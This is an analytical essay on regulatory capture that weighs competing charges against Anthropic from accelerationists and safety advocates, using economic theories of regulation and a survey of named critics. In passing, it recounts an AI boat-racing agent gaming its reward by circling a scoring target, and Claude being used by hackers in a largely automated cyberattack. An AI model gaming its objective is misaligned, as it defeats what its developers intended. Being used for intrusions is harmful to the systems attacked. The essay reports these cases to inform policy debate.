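# What attacks on Anthropic from accelerationists and safety advocates show about regulatory capture

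## Anthropic, its two sets of critics and what regulatory capture means

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president, founded the company in 2021 with a focus on AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), its revenue reached US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from US$1.4 billion a year earlier. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported that the company ended that day valued at US$1.3 trillion.

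The company also warns that the technology it sells could cause a catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems might help produce biological weapons, or that their own misbehaviour might in extreme cases threaten humanity. Anthropic explains why it builds such systems anyway in what it calls Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less cautious rivals. That argument depends on a guess about what those rivals would do if Anthropic stopped.

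Two camps attack Anthropic over this from opposite sides. Accelerationists want AI built quickly with few new rules, and the label commonly includes officials and investors who agree with them on regulation. They accuse Anthropic of frightening governments into adopting rules that serve the company. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

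Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want binding limits on the companies developing it. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about while lobbying for limits too weak to contain it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei tells readers the danger is serious and then rules out any response that would require great sacrifice. Amodei counts Anthropic among the "safety advocates", so this second dispute is partly between people who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

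Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" when they warn about AI. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that the staff are genuinely worried but still called the company's mission hypocritical. Critics can therefore accept that Anthropic believes its warnings and still accuse it of hypocrisy. What a charge of regulatory capture requires is a separate question, which economists have debated for half a century.

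### How a rule can come to serve the firms it regulates

Regulatory capture usually means that rules or regulators serve the regulated firm's interest at the public's expense. The idea comes mainly from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit".

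Stigler started from the fact that the state, unlike any company, can compel people. An industry might want four things from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restraints on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and help in fixing prices. Stigler used the quota on oil imports to explain why an industry might not choose cash. The quota cost Americans some $5 billion a year in higher prices, and half that sum in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as well. But refiners preferred the quota, he argued, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation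 in 1938.

The accelerationists' charge relies on this account, with AI developers in place of refiners. But Stigler's evidence was less one-sided than his thesis. He used three variables to explain the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s: how many trucks farmers owned, how exposed the railroads were to competition from trucks, and how good the roads were. All three had the effect he expected. The first two reflect private interests. He included the third because the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking up poor roads, which is a legitimate reason for a weight limit.

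In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how respectable and private reasons for supporting a regulation can work together. Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he might get rid of costly ones. He named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed legal competitors for a day.

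In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care about a rule's details, while Baptists may care only about the principle. A bootlegger will support a ban on selling alcohol on Sunday but not a ban on drinking it. Yandle's favourite case was the American clean-air law of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the law.

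Sacks accuses Anthropic of playing both parts, the Baptist who makes the moral case for regulation and the bootlegger who profits from it. Yandle allowed for one group doing both. He described American corn growers as bootleggers "in Baptist costumes" when they took up global warming just as their ethanol subsidy came under threat. But he did not explain how to tell a company that uses moral arguments as a cover from one that believes them and also stands to profit. The closest he came was his advice to look at a rule's details, such as exemptions for existing producers or stricter standards for new ones.

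*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when a firm would welcome a rule that costs it money too, which neither Stigler nor Yandle did. The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm's profit is (p − AC) × x, where p is the price, AC its average cost per unit and x the number of units it sells. When a rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms cut back and the price goes up. If the dominant firm keeps selling the same amount, its profit changes by (Δp − ΔAC) × x, so it gains whenever the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

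Suppose a large firm lobbies for a safety rule that adds $1 to its own cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. If customers cannot do without the product, the price can rise by the full $3, leaving the large firm $2 a unit better off. If customers can easily switch to something else, the price hardly moves and the firm loses nearly $1 a unit. An AI company could face the second case, since a law in one country may not cover foreign models that customers could use instead.

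A fixed testing cost does not change what it costs to serve one more customer, so it should have little effect on the prices of firms already in the market. It can still keep a new firm out, because entering is worthwhile only if the firm can cover all of its costs, including testing.

A year later, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, turned this into a limited test of motive. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring the firm monopoly profits, one can discard the self-interested explanation of the rule. If it could, the motive remains unsettled, because the public-spirited and self-interested explanations are "not mutually exclusive", so the same regulation may benefit consumers and enrich some producers. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has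 made a similar point about drug approval. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective may be good for health on balance, but large firms bear the expense far more easily than small innovators do. An advantage for big companies is close to a standard side effect of costly safety rules. Finding one in a bill that Anthropic supports would be a reason to look harder, but would not show that the company's motive was self-interested.

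### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler went further in a later note, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." On this view, a rule's purpose can be inferred from who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote this line in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but reject it, because every regulation moves money around and anyone looking for winners will find some. They quote the novelist P. D. James, "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive," to make the same objection to arguments from motive.

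Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- Offer a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what would serve the public that is definite enough for someone to show it wrong.
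- Show that policy shifted away from that standard and toward what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because, he said, the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only what one interested observer predicted and is not direct evidence of what the commission later did. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a demonstrated American case, but that even it fails on the third point.

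One objection is that companies seldom write down a plan to cheat the public, so a standard like this will miss the careful ones. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may under-diagnose capture, but they think over-diagnosis is far more common. They also accept that citizens and policymakers will have to make practical judgments on inconclusive evidence, which seems right. A legislator can decide how far to trust Anthropic's testimony without proof of capture, but someone who publicly claims that capture is happening needs much more evidence than a motive.

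The three conditions also distinguish capture from lobbying and from sincere advocacy that happens to be profitable. Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and on its own it meets at most part of the third condition. Sacks alleges a capture "strategy", which strictly means only an attempt. If no law moved away from the public interest, no capture occurred, whatever anyone intended. If Anthropic sincerely campaigns for a rule that protects the public, the second condition isn't met, even if the company makes money from the rule.

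A company that sincerely supports a bad rule is harder to classify. Stigler looks at effects, so on his view its sincerity doesn't matter. Carpenter and Moss call it capture only if the industry "knowingly" pushes policy away from the public interest, which excludes honest mistakes. But a company that sincerely believes in a danger can still favour particular clauses for its own advantage. Albergotti judges that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about the danger, but that doesn't settle why they favour one threshold or exemption over another.

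### Two forms of capture under one name

Stigler had in mind capture through rules heavy enough to keep competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than would serve the public interest, so that it costs and constrains them less. They say that much of the public argument about capture in recent decades has really been about the corrosive kind. Under the George W. Bush administration, by their account, one favoured tool of corrosive capture was preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones.

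The dispute over Anthropic conflates the two. Sacks alleged an entry barrier when he held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. The safety advocates' complaint is about corrosion, whether or not they use the word. Sacks's claim requires evidence of costs that fall harder on Anthropic's rivals than on Anthropic, while the advocates would need to identify a provision that would have bound the company and find signs that Anthropic helped remove or soften it.

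The two accusations, that a law is too heavy and that it is too light, can both be true. A law might require enough paperwork to discourage a small developer while permitting a trillion-dollar one to do everything it had already planned. Both accusations would be false if the law exempted small firms and placed real restraints on large ones.

A finding of capture also doesn't settle what to do about the law. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it completely, from weak capture, where an industry has reduced the rule's benefits but the public still gains something. If Anthropic changed a useful law slightly in its own favour, that would be a reason to amend the law rather than scrap it.

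### Three explanations

A company might draw both accusations at once for at least three reasons. First, it may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous enough to need binding rules and valuable enough to keep building, which would displease anyone who rejects either belief. If so, one would expect it to keep to its position when doing so hurts its business, and to accept rules that harm it more than they harm its competitors.

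Or Anthropic may have presented itself as cautious because that reputation is commercially valuable with customers, recruits and officials. If so, its support for regulation should be strongest where the details suit it, and should weaken once a rule starts to restrict what it does.

The remaining possibility is that the critics are judging the company by different standards. A critic who wants no new rules will find almost any regulation Anthropic supports excessive, while one who wants rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe may find the same regulation too weak. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the two camps start from different models of the public interest, so they could agree on every fact about the company's conduct and still accuse it of opposite faults.

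These explanations can overlap. A company may believe what it says and also notice that saying it is profitable. Different baselines are compatible with either motive because they explain the criticism, not the company's conduct. None of the three explanations is enough to show whether capture has occurred. A cynical company can back a law that serves the public well, and a sincere one can knowingly skew a clause in its own favour because it believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

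## What each camp accuses Anthropic of, and what it compares the company with

### The October 2025 exchange

Sacks made his accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to a talk by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work. Clark had given the talk at a conference in Berkeley and published the text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), on 13 October. He compared people today to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", and some people are spending tremendous sums to convince everyone that it is only a pile of clothes.

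Clark had two main reasons for being afraid. The first was that AI systems can pursue goals their makers didn't quite intend. In 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, an AI system steering a boat in a video game was supposed to finish a race, but its training rewarded a high score, so it drove in circles and kept setting the boat on fire to hit the same scoring barrel. The second was that he saw a path to AI systems designing their successors, because they were already contributing code to the tools that train new models.

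Clark's proposal was mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish more, such as economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misbehaving systems for people worried about those. Nothing on his list would obviously keep a competitor out of the market. But he also said that a crisis would surely come, that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best course for now was to tell far more people what the labs were worried about. Anyone who already thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation will read this as a description of how it does so, though a frightened person who expected a crisis would say the same thing.

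Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy and of being mainly to blame for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quoted both sentences, and neither included evidence.

Anthropic did help to preserve state AI regulation. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that the company had repeatedly opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. It was also the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is harder to support, because the Senate rejected the ten-year block by 99 votes to 1, and one company is unlikely to account for that margin.

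Sacks was comparing the company with a country in which states make no AI rules of their own. He had argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would stifle American companies and could make them lose a race with China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House colleague, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. By that standard, even a mild state law does harm, whatever its details. Sacks has since made an accusation that does depend on a law's details. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks Anthropic wants rules so stringent that only Anthropic can easily comply with them. That would be false of any rule that startups can meet or are exempt from.

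Several people who joined the dispute had a stake in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side with a single word, runs the rival lab xAI. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic*, which belongs to neither camp, agreed that regulatory capture is a real concern in AI but mocked Sacks, a venture capitalist with a government post, for being the one to raise it. Neither Sacks's interests nor Anthropic's financial interest settles whether the charge is true.

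### How far Amodei's answer goes

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied at greater length on 21 October. He said that he and the administration wanted the same thing, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. He devoted much of *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) to supporting this claim, citing a $200 million defence agreement, praising Trump's plan for AI and defending Claude against complaints of political bias. Only his points about startups and federal law are relevant to the charge of regulatory capture.

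He wrote that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups, that they are among its most important customers, and that damaging them would make no sense. He is right that Anthropic has good reason to want more companies building products on Claude. But the charge is about an entry barrier, which would keep out companies training models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic has no such reason to want more of those.

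Amodei's other point about startups is better. He says that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. A company trying to load costs onto newcomers would have had little reason to suggest it. But the exemption doesn't apply to the other state bills Sacks was complaining about, and it doesn't help a large rival such as Meta. A successful newcomer might also outgrow it quickly. Amodei says in the same statement that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

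Amodei said that Anthropic had long preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. Sacks also dislikes the patchwork, so the two are closer on this than their quarrel suggests, but they differ over what should happen until Congress acts. Amodei objected to the ten-year block on state laws because it offered no federal rule to replace them, and he backed SB 53 because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

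Anthropic's earlier statements also favored a federal standard, so he did not invent the preference to placate Sacks. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which the company wrote before the dispute, praised much of the administration's plan and asked for national transparency standards to go with it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it looked forward to working with policymakers in Washington. But a company might want a single federal standard because it would be stronger or simpler to follow, or because one legislature is easier to lobby than fifty, and the statement gives no evidence of which of these reasons Anthropic had.

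### LeCun and open models

A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific charge in a reply to Senator Chris Murphy. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, and said their aim was to have open-source models "regulated out of existence". Murphy had called for tougher AI regulation after Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025 that hackers had used Claude in a large cyberattack with little human involvement. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reproduced LeCun's post.

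LeCun's standard is a world in which open models, which anyone can download and adapt, circulate freely. He has held to it for years. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported him making much the same accusation against Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The catastrophe he feared was a handful of companies controlling AI. He does not reject every limit. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he told TechCentral.ie in 2026, after leaving Meta. His charge predates the cyberattack report by two years, so it can't have started as a reaction to it. He already held this view while at Meta, which published open models of its own.

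His evidence was thin. He called Anthropic's studies "dubious" and reposted an analysis by someone who had asked Claude whether the report proved its claims. A chatbot can identify missing proof in the text, but it has no access to what Anthropic's investigators saw.

Security specialists with no obvious stake in the regulatory fight also had doubts. One critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic spent the whole report showing how useful its AI could be to intruders and neglected defenders. *Security Researchers Question Whether Coding Agents Allow Unprecedented Automated Attacks* said that AI probably makes hacking faster, but reported doubts about Anthropic's account of this attack.

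If these critics are right, Anthropic oversold a finding, which would be a reason to trust its warnings about danger less. It would not show that Anthropic did so to get open models banned, since a company might exaggerate for publicity or to impress customers. The incident also suited that purpose poorly, because the hackers were using Claude, a closed model. Anthropic could argue that a closed developer can at least spot such users and cut them off, which nobody can do once a model can be downloaded. But The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes Murphy as calling for tougher regulation in general, and LeCun did not point to a proposal from Anthropic that would restrict open models.

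### Samin's dossier and its sources

Safety advocates judge Anthropic by other standards, including what the company itself has said. In late November 2025, one advocate, Mikhail Samin, published a long dossier arguing that Anthropic's staff should not trust its leaders. He accused them of breaking promises, misleading employees and investors, and lobbying against the kind of regulation they had once recommended. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

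Some of Samin's evidence comes from public documents that anyone can check. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if making advanced AI safe might prove extremely hard, until it had good evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that there would be no way to control the technology. He told the Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing and audits of AI models, but two years later he argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency. Samin also compared successive versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules for its own safeguards, and found that some commitments had disappeared.

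Other claims rest on named sources. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen each believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as more capable than those models. Some employees remembered the policy as a general aim, not a promise, and Samin produces no document that settles the matter. He has better evidence about severance agreements. Neel Nanda, who had left the company, confirmed that his agreement forbade him to criticize Anthropic or to reveal that restriction. A co-founder had described some of the agreements as only "unclear" on this point.

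The claims that matter most for capture come largely from people Samin does not name. They include the following:

- Anthropic's leaders tried to kill SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024, and softened their opposition only because staff objected.
- Its representatives privately told European policymakers that governments should not make policies like the RSP compulsory.
- Clark urged a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, in December 2024 to support a federal law overriding state AI laws.

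Samin writes that he reviewed supporting documents in some cases and is confident that his sources were in a position to know. He also says he could not confirm one allegation, about Anthropic's motive for supporting a rule on chip exports, with several independent sources. That is reasonably careful, but readers still can't check the other allegations, except partly in the case of SB 1047. The public letters show Anthropic asking for weaker provisions in that bill. As evidence that Anthropic tried to kill it, Samin also cites the company's public proposal of amendments that touched on the work of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. The physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark called this "a cynical procedural move", while Anthropic said it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier AI safety. The claims about what Anthropic's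 leaders intended in private, and about whether only staff pressure restrained them, still depend on the unnamed sources.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, objected that Samin never said whether "untrustworthy" meant less trustworthy than other AI labs or than companies in general. Ngo also thought Samin had paid too little attention to the possibility that leaders can change their minds. Samin did address this in the dossier, arguing that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views should have moved in various directions, but that they kept moving toward fewer constraints on the company.

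This argument has some force, but less than Samin gives it. Honest changes of mind can all go the same way if they respond to the same steady pressure, such as competition from other labs. And someone collecting a company's broken promises will leave out the cases where it became stricter. Another reader of the dossier suggested that the leaders may mean well but tell the story in self-serving ways, without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Leaders like that would leave behind much the same documents.

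### Critics who object to Anthropic's existence

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the training programme AI Safety Camp, holds Anthropic to a stricter standard than its own promises. He argued in 2025 that its founders had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists" from the start. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's founders worked on a 2020 paper showing that such models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase. Ellen thinks this finding showed every competitor what to do next.

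The founders' usual defence is that someone else would have done it anyway. Ellen doubts this. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he points out that Google had invented the underlying technology but did not invest heavily in it until ChatGPT appeared, and that Chinese investors also held back until then. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky gave the current version of the defence to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win.

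Ellen and Karnofsky may both be right, because they are talking about different years. One company's restraint could have mattered in 2019, when hardly anyone else was building large language models, but achieved little in 2025, when several companies were racing to build them. If so, Karnofsky has a reason for Anthropic to keep going, but he has no answer to the complaint that its founders helped start the race.

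Ellen takes his standard of safety from aviation and medical devices, where makers must define what a product is for and get approval before selling it. He grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but still considers it reckless. He also admits that his critique is "not a balanced analysis".

One of Ellen's arguments resembles Sacks's, except that Sacks thinks Anthropic's warnings help it get regulation, while Ellen suspects its choice of warnings helps it avoid regulation. He suspects that the company campaigns about dangers it can address cheaply, such as chatbots that give advice on biological weapons, and says little about ones that would cost it business, such as government surveillance. He is "not super confident" of this.

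Shapira objects to the example Anthropic sets. Debating the YouTuber Rob Miles in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*, he accused AI companies of "tractability washing", meaning that they set up a safety team and carry on building, which makes safety look like a problem a good team can solve in time. He argued that if the problem might be too hard for that, the grown-up response would be to discuss stopping. Albergotti quoted Shapira's conclusion that Anthropic is arguably the worst offender, because everyone else can say that even the people who care about safety are building AI.

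Miles was less sure. He thought companies that are going to exist anyway should have people inside who understand the danger, and he saw plausible arguments on both sides about how hard the problem is. He wanted Anthropic to be candid with governments. It could explain that it was competing because it thought itself better equipped than others, and add that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards this thing."

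Karnofsky's point about rivals doesn't apply to this request, because Miles was not asking Anthropic to slow down alone. A company can tell a government that it would welcome a halt for everyone without falling behind its competitors. Saying so might hurt it in other ways, for instance with investors, and that would make the statement more informative than another warning about danger.

Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects even Miles's compromise. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, Shapira recorded her saying that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. She also applied the term "regulatory capture" to Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had faulted Amodei for ruling out any response that demands great sacrifice. Mowshowitz is not a regulator, so she seems to use the term to mean little more than being too close to the industry. Standards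 within the safety camp differ so much that Elmore sees even a critic who finds Anthropic too timid as part of the problem.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different difficulty when he interviewed Clark. Amodei had said that letting China buy advanced chips was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson noted that American law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why it should let them build AI for profit. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society will have to decide how to govern such factories. His answer explains why a complete ban would also block useful products, but not why a private company should own the factory, which was Thompson's question.

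### The standards side by side

In September 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, surveyed what the leading American developers were publicly asking governments for. He judged Anthropic the best of them. It supported SB 53, which OpenAI opposed, and it opposed overriding state laws, while OpenAI, Meta and Google favoured doing so. He also considered its policy recommendations better for safety than the others'. But he found that all the companies opposed strong regulation to some degree, and wrote that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". His impression was that SB 53 was too weak to make much difference, though he deferred somewhat to experts who were more hopeful.

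The table shows what each critic alleges and what they compare Anthropic with. Few say what would change their minds, so the last column is partly inferred from what they propose.

| Critic | Charge | Baseline | What would probably satisfy the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Anthropic uses fear to get state rules that hurt startups | No new state rules | An end to its support for state AI laws |
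| LeCun | It exaggerates danger so that governments will suppress open models | Free circulation of open models | Safety rules that leave open models alone |
| Samin | It breaks promises and works to weaken laws | Anthropic's past promises | Support for binding rules, stronger internal governance and an open call to stop everyone |
| Stein-Perlman | It resists rules beyond transparency | Other companies, and also strong regulation | Support for rules that restrict what developers do |
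| Ellen | Its founders sped up AI in the name of safety | Safety practice in aviation and medicine | An end to scaling, and approval before release |
| Shapira | It makes a reckless project look respectable | What the danger would warrant | A halt to its own work and lobbying for a general one |
| Miles | It is not open enough with governments | What the danger would warrant | A plain statement that it would be better if nobody were building superintelligence |
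| Elmore | It gives safety-minded people a reason to join the race | A pause in AI development | Their departure, and a pause |

Samin and Ellen both concede that Anthropic has behaved better than at least some of its rivals, and Stein-Perlman found the same. Safety advocates tend to rate the company fairly well when they compare it with other companies. They judge it more harshly when they compare it with its promises or with what they think the danger requires. Sacks and Stein-Perlman agree that Anthropic accepts more regulation than its competitors do, but Sacks objects to this, while Stein-Perlman counts it in the company's favour.

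### Which charges conflict

Some of the accusations contradict each other on matters of fact, so different standards don't fully explain the disagreement. The clearest example is the size of the danger from AI, which Sacks and LeCun think Anthropic exaggerates. Samin thinks its leaders are far less worried about human extinction than the evidence warrants. In *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, Shapira and his guest Harlan Stewart made a similar complaint about one of Amodei's essays. Anthropic could be overstating one risk, such as cyberattacks, while understating another. But it can't be both overstating and understating the risk of losing control of AI, and knowing more about the company wouldn't show which side is right.

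The two camps' accusations also conflict over startups. In 2025 Clark criticized the RAISE Act, a New York bill on advanced AI, saying its fines could hurt smaller companies. Sacks says something similar about state regulation in general. Samin called Clark's statement false because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. If a threshold like that doesn't protect startups, Clark's criticism has some merit. If it does, the $500 million revenue exemption in SB 53 should protect them too, which makes Sacks's complaint much weaker for that law.

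The story about Clark and Obernolte is a problem for Sacks as well. If Anthropic was privately asking Congress to override state AI laws in December 2024, it seems unlikely to have been leading a state regulatory frenzy ten months later, although it might have changed its mind in between. The story would also support Amodei's claim that he had long preferred federal rules. Samin does not name his source, but he published the story to criticize Anthropic, not to help it against the White House.

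Safety advocates disagree about whether Anthropic is dishonest. Samin accuses its leadership of deception, but Shapira told Miles that he doesn't think most people in AI companies are actively deceptive, and that what they say in public is mostly what they tell themselves. Shapira's charge of recklessness therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic being insincere, but much of Samin's criticism does.

Many of the remaining charges can be true at the same time. Anthropic may be better than its rivals, worse than its promises and far less cautious than the danger demands. LeCun's charge is also compatible with Stein-Perlman's, since a company could resist any requirement beyond transparency for its own closed models and still welcome heavy restrictions on open ones. To show that Anthropic did this, LeCun would need to identify a provision against open models that it had asked for, and he did not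 name one in his reply to Murphy.

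## What criticism from both sides can prove in principle

Accelerationists and safety advocates judge Anthropic by different standards, but their shared disapproval could still be evidence about the company's motives. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same attacks would have been if Anthropic had other motives.

### A line with two thresholds

AI policies can be arranged on a line from 0, no rules at all, to 100, a complete halt to development. Accelerationists attack any policy above some threshold, and safety advocates attack any policy below a threshold of their own. If the accelerationists' threshold is 10 and the safety advocates' is 70, both camps would attack a company at 15, which wants developers to publish a few documents. They would also attack a company at 65, which wants the government to license every large model, even though the two companies would agree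 on very little. The attacks alone show only that a company is somewhere between 10 and 70.

Both camps can attack a company for its position only if there is a gap between what they will accept. If accelerationists tolerated everything up to 60 and safety advocates everything from 40, a company at 50 would have no critics, and no position on the line would draw criticism from both camps. An attack from both sides is therefore partly evidence about what the critics will accept.

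The gap between Anthropic's critics is very wide. Sacks objects to state AI rules in general, which puts his limit near 0, and Elmore wants a pause, which puts hers close to 100. Almost any company that supports a state law and keeps training models will fall between them. Anthropic's main rivals wanted to override state laws, so Sacks had no reason to attack them on that point.

The thresholds partly reflect forecasts about AI. As Albergotti describes the dispute, Sacks expects AI to improve gradually under continued human supervision, while Clark thinks it may eventually learn to improve itself. Someone with Sacks's forecast will think few rules are worth having, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting them.

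This model doesn't include motive. One company might be at 30 because its leaders think that is best for the public, and another because its lawyers have worked out that it would hurt competitors most. Critics who object to 30 will attack both companies.

A sudden change in the criticism might be more revealing, but it is ambiguous too. Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". The company might have moved away from them, they might have just discovered its existing position, or they might have started to want more. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that Anthropic seemed roughly fine with a compromise he "would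 now find unacceptable" even on good terms. The "now" suggests that his own threshold had risen.

### The middle-ground fallacy

Criticism from both sides does not show that a company has probably got things about right. Inferring that a position is correct because it lies between two others is the middle-ground fallacy. If one witness says that a meeting took place on Monday and another says Friday, nobody concludes that it took place on Wednesday. A compromise may still be the best policy, but it needs a separate justification.

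The midpoint is also easy to move without new evidence about AI. If one camp wants 0 and the other wants 70, the midpoint is 35. If the second camp raises its demand to 100, the midpoint becomes 50.

The political scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein made a related complaint about American political reporting, that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality" (quoted in PressThink's *Asymmetry between the major parties fries the circuits of the mainstream press*). A position halfway between the safety advocates' and Sacks's is badly wrong if AI is as dangerous as the advocates think, and badly wrong in the other direction if Sacks is right.

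*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that some regulation is always safer than none. It models a company that builds general-purpose AI, specialists who adapt it to particular uses, and a regulator that can set a minimum safety standard for one or both. In the model, weak standards for the specialists alone can leave the technology less safe than no regulation would, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together. SB 53 applies to developers, so this result is not a criticism of that law.

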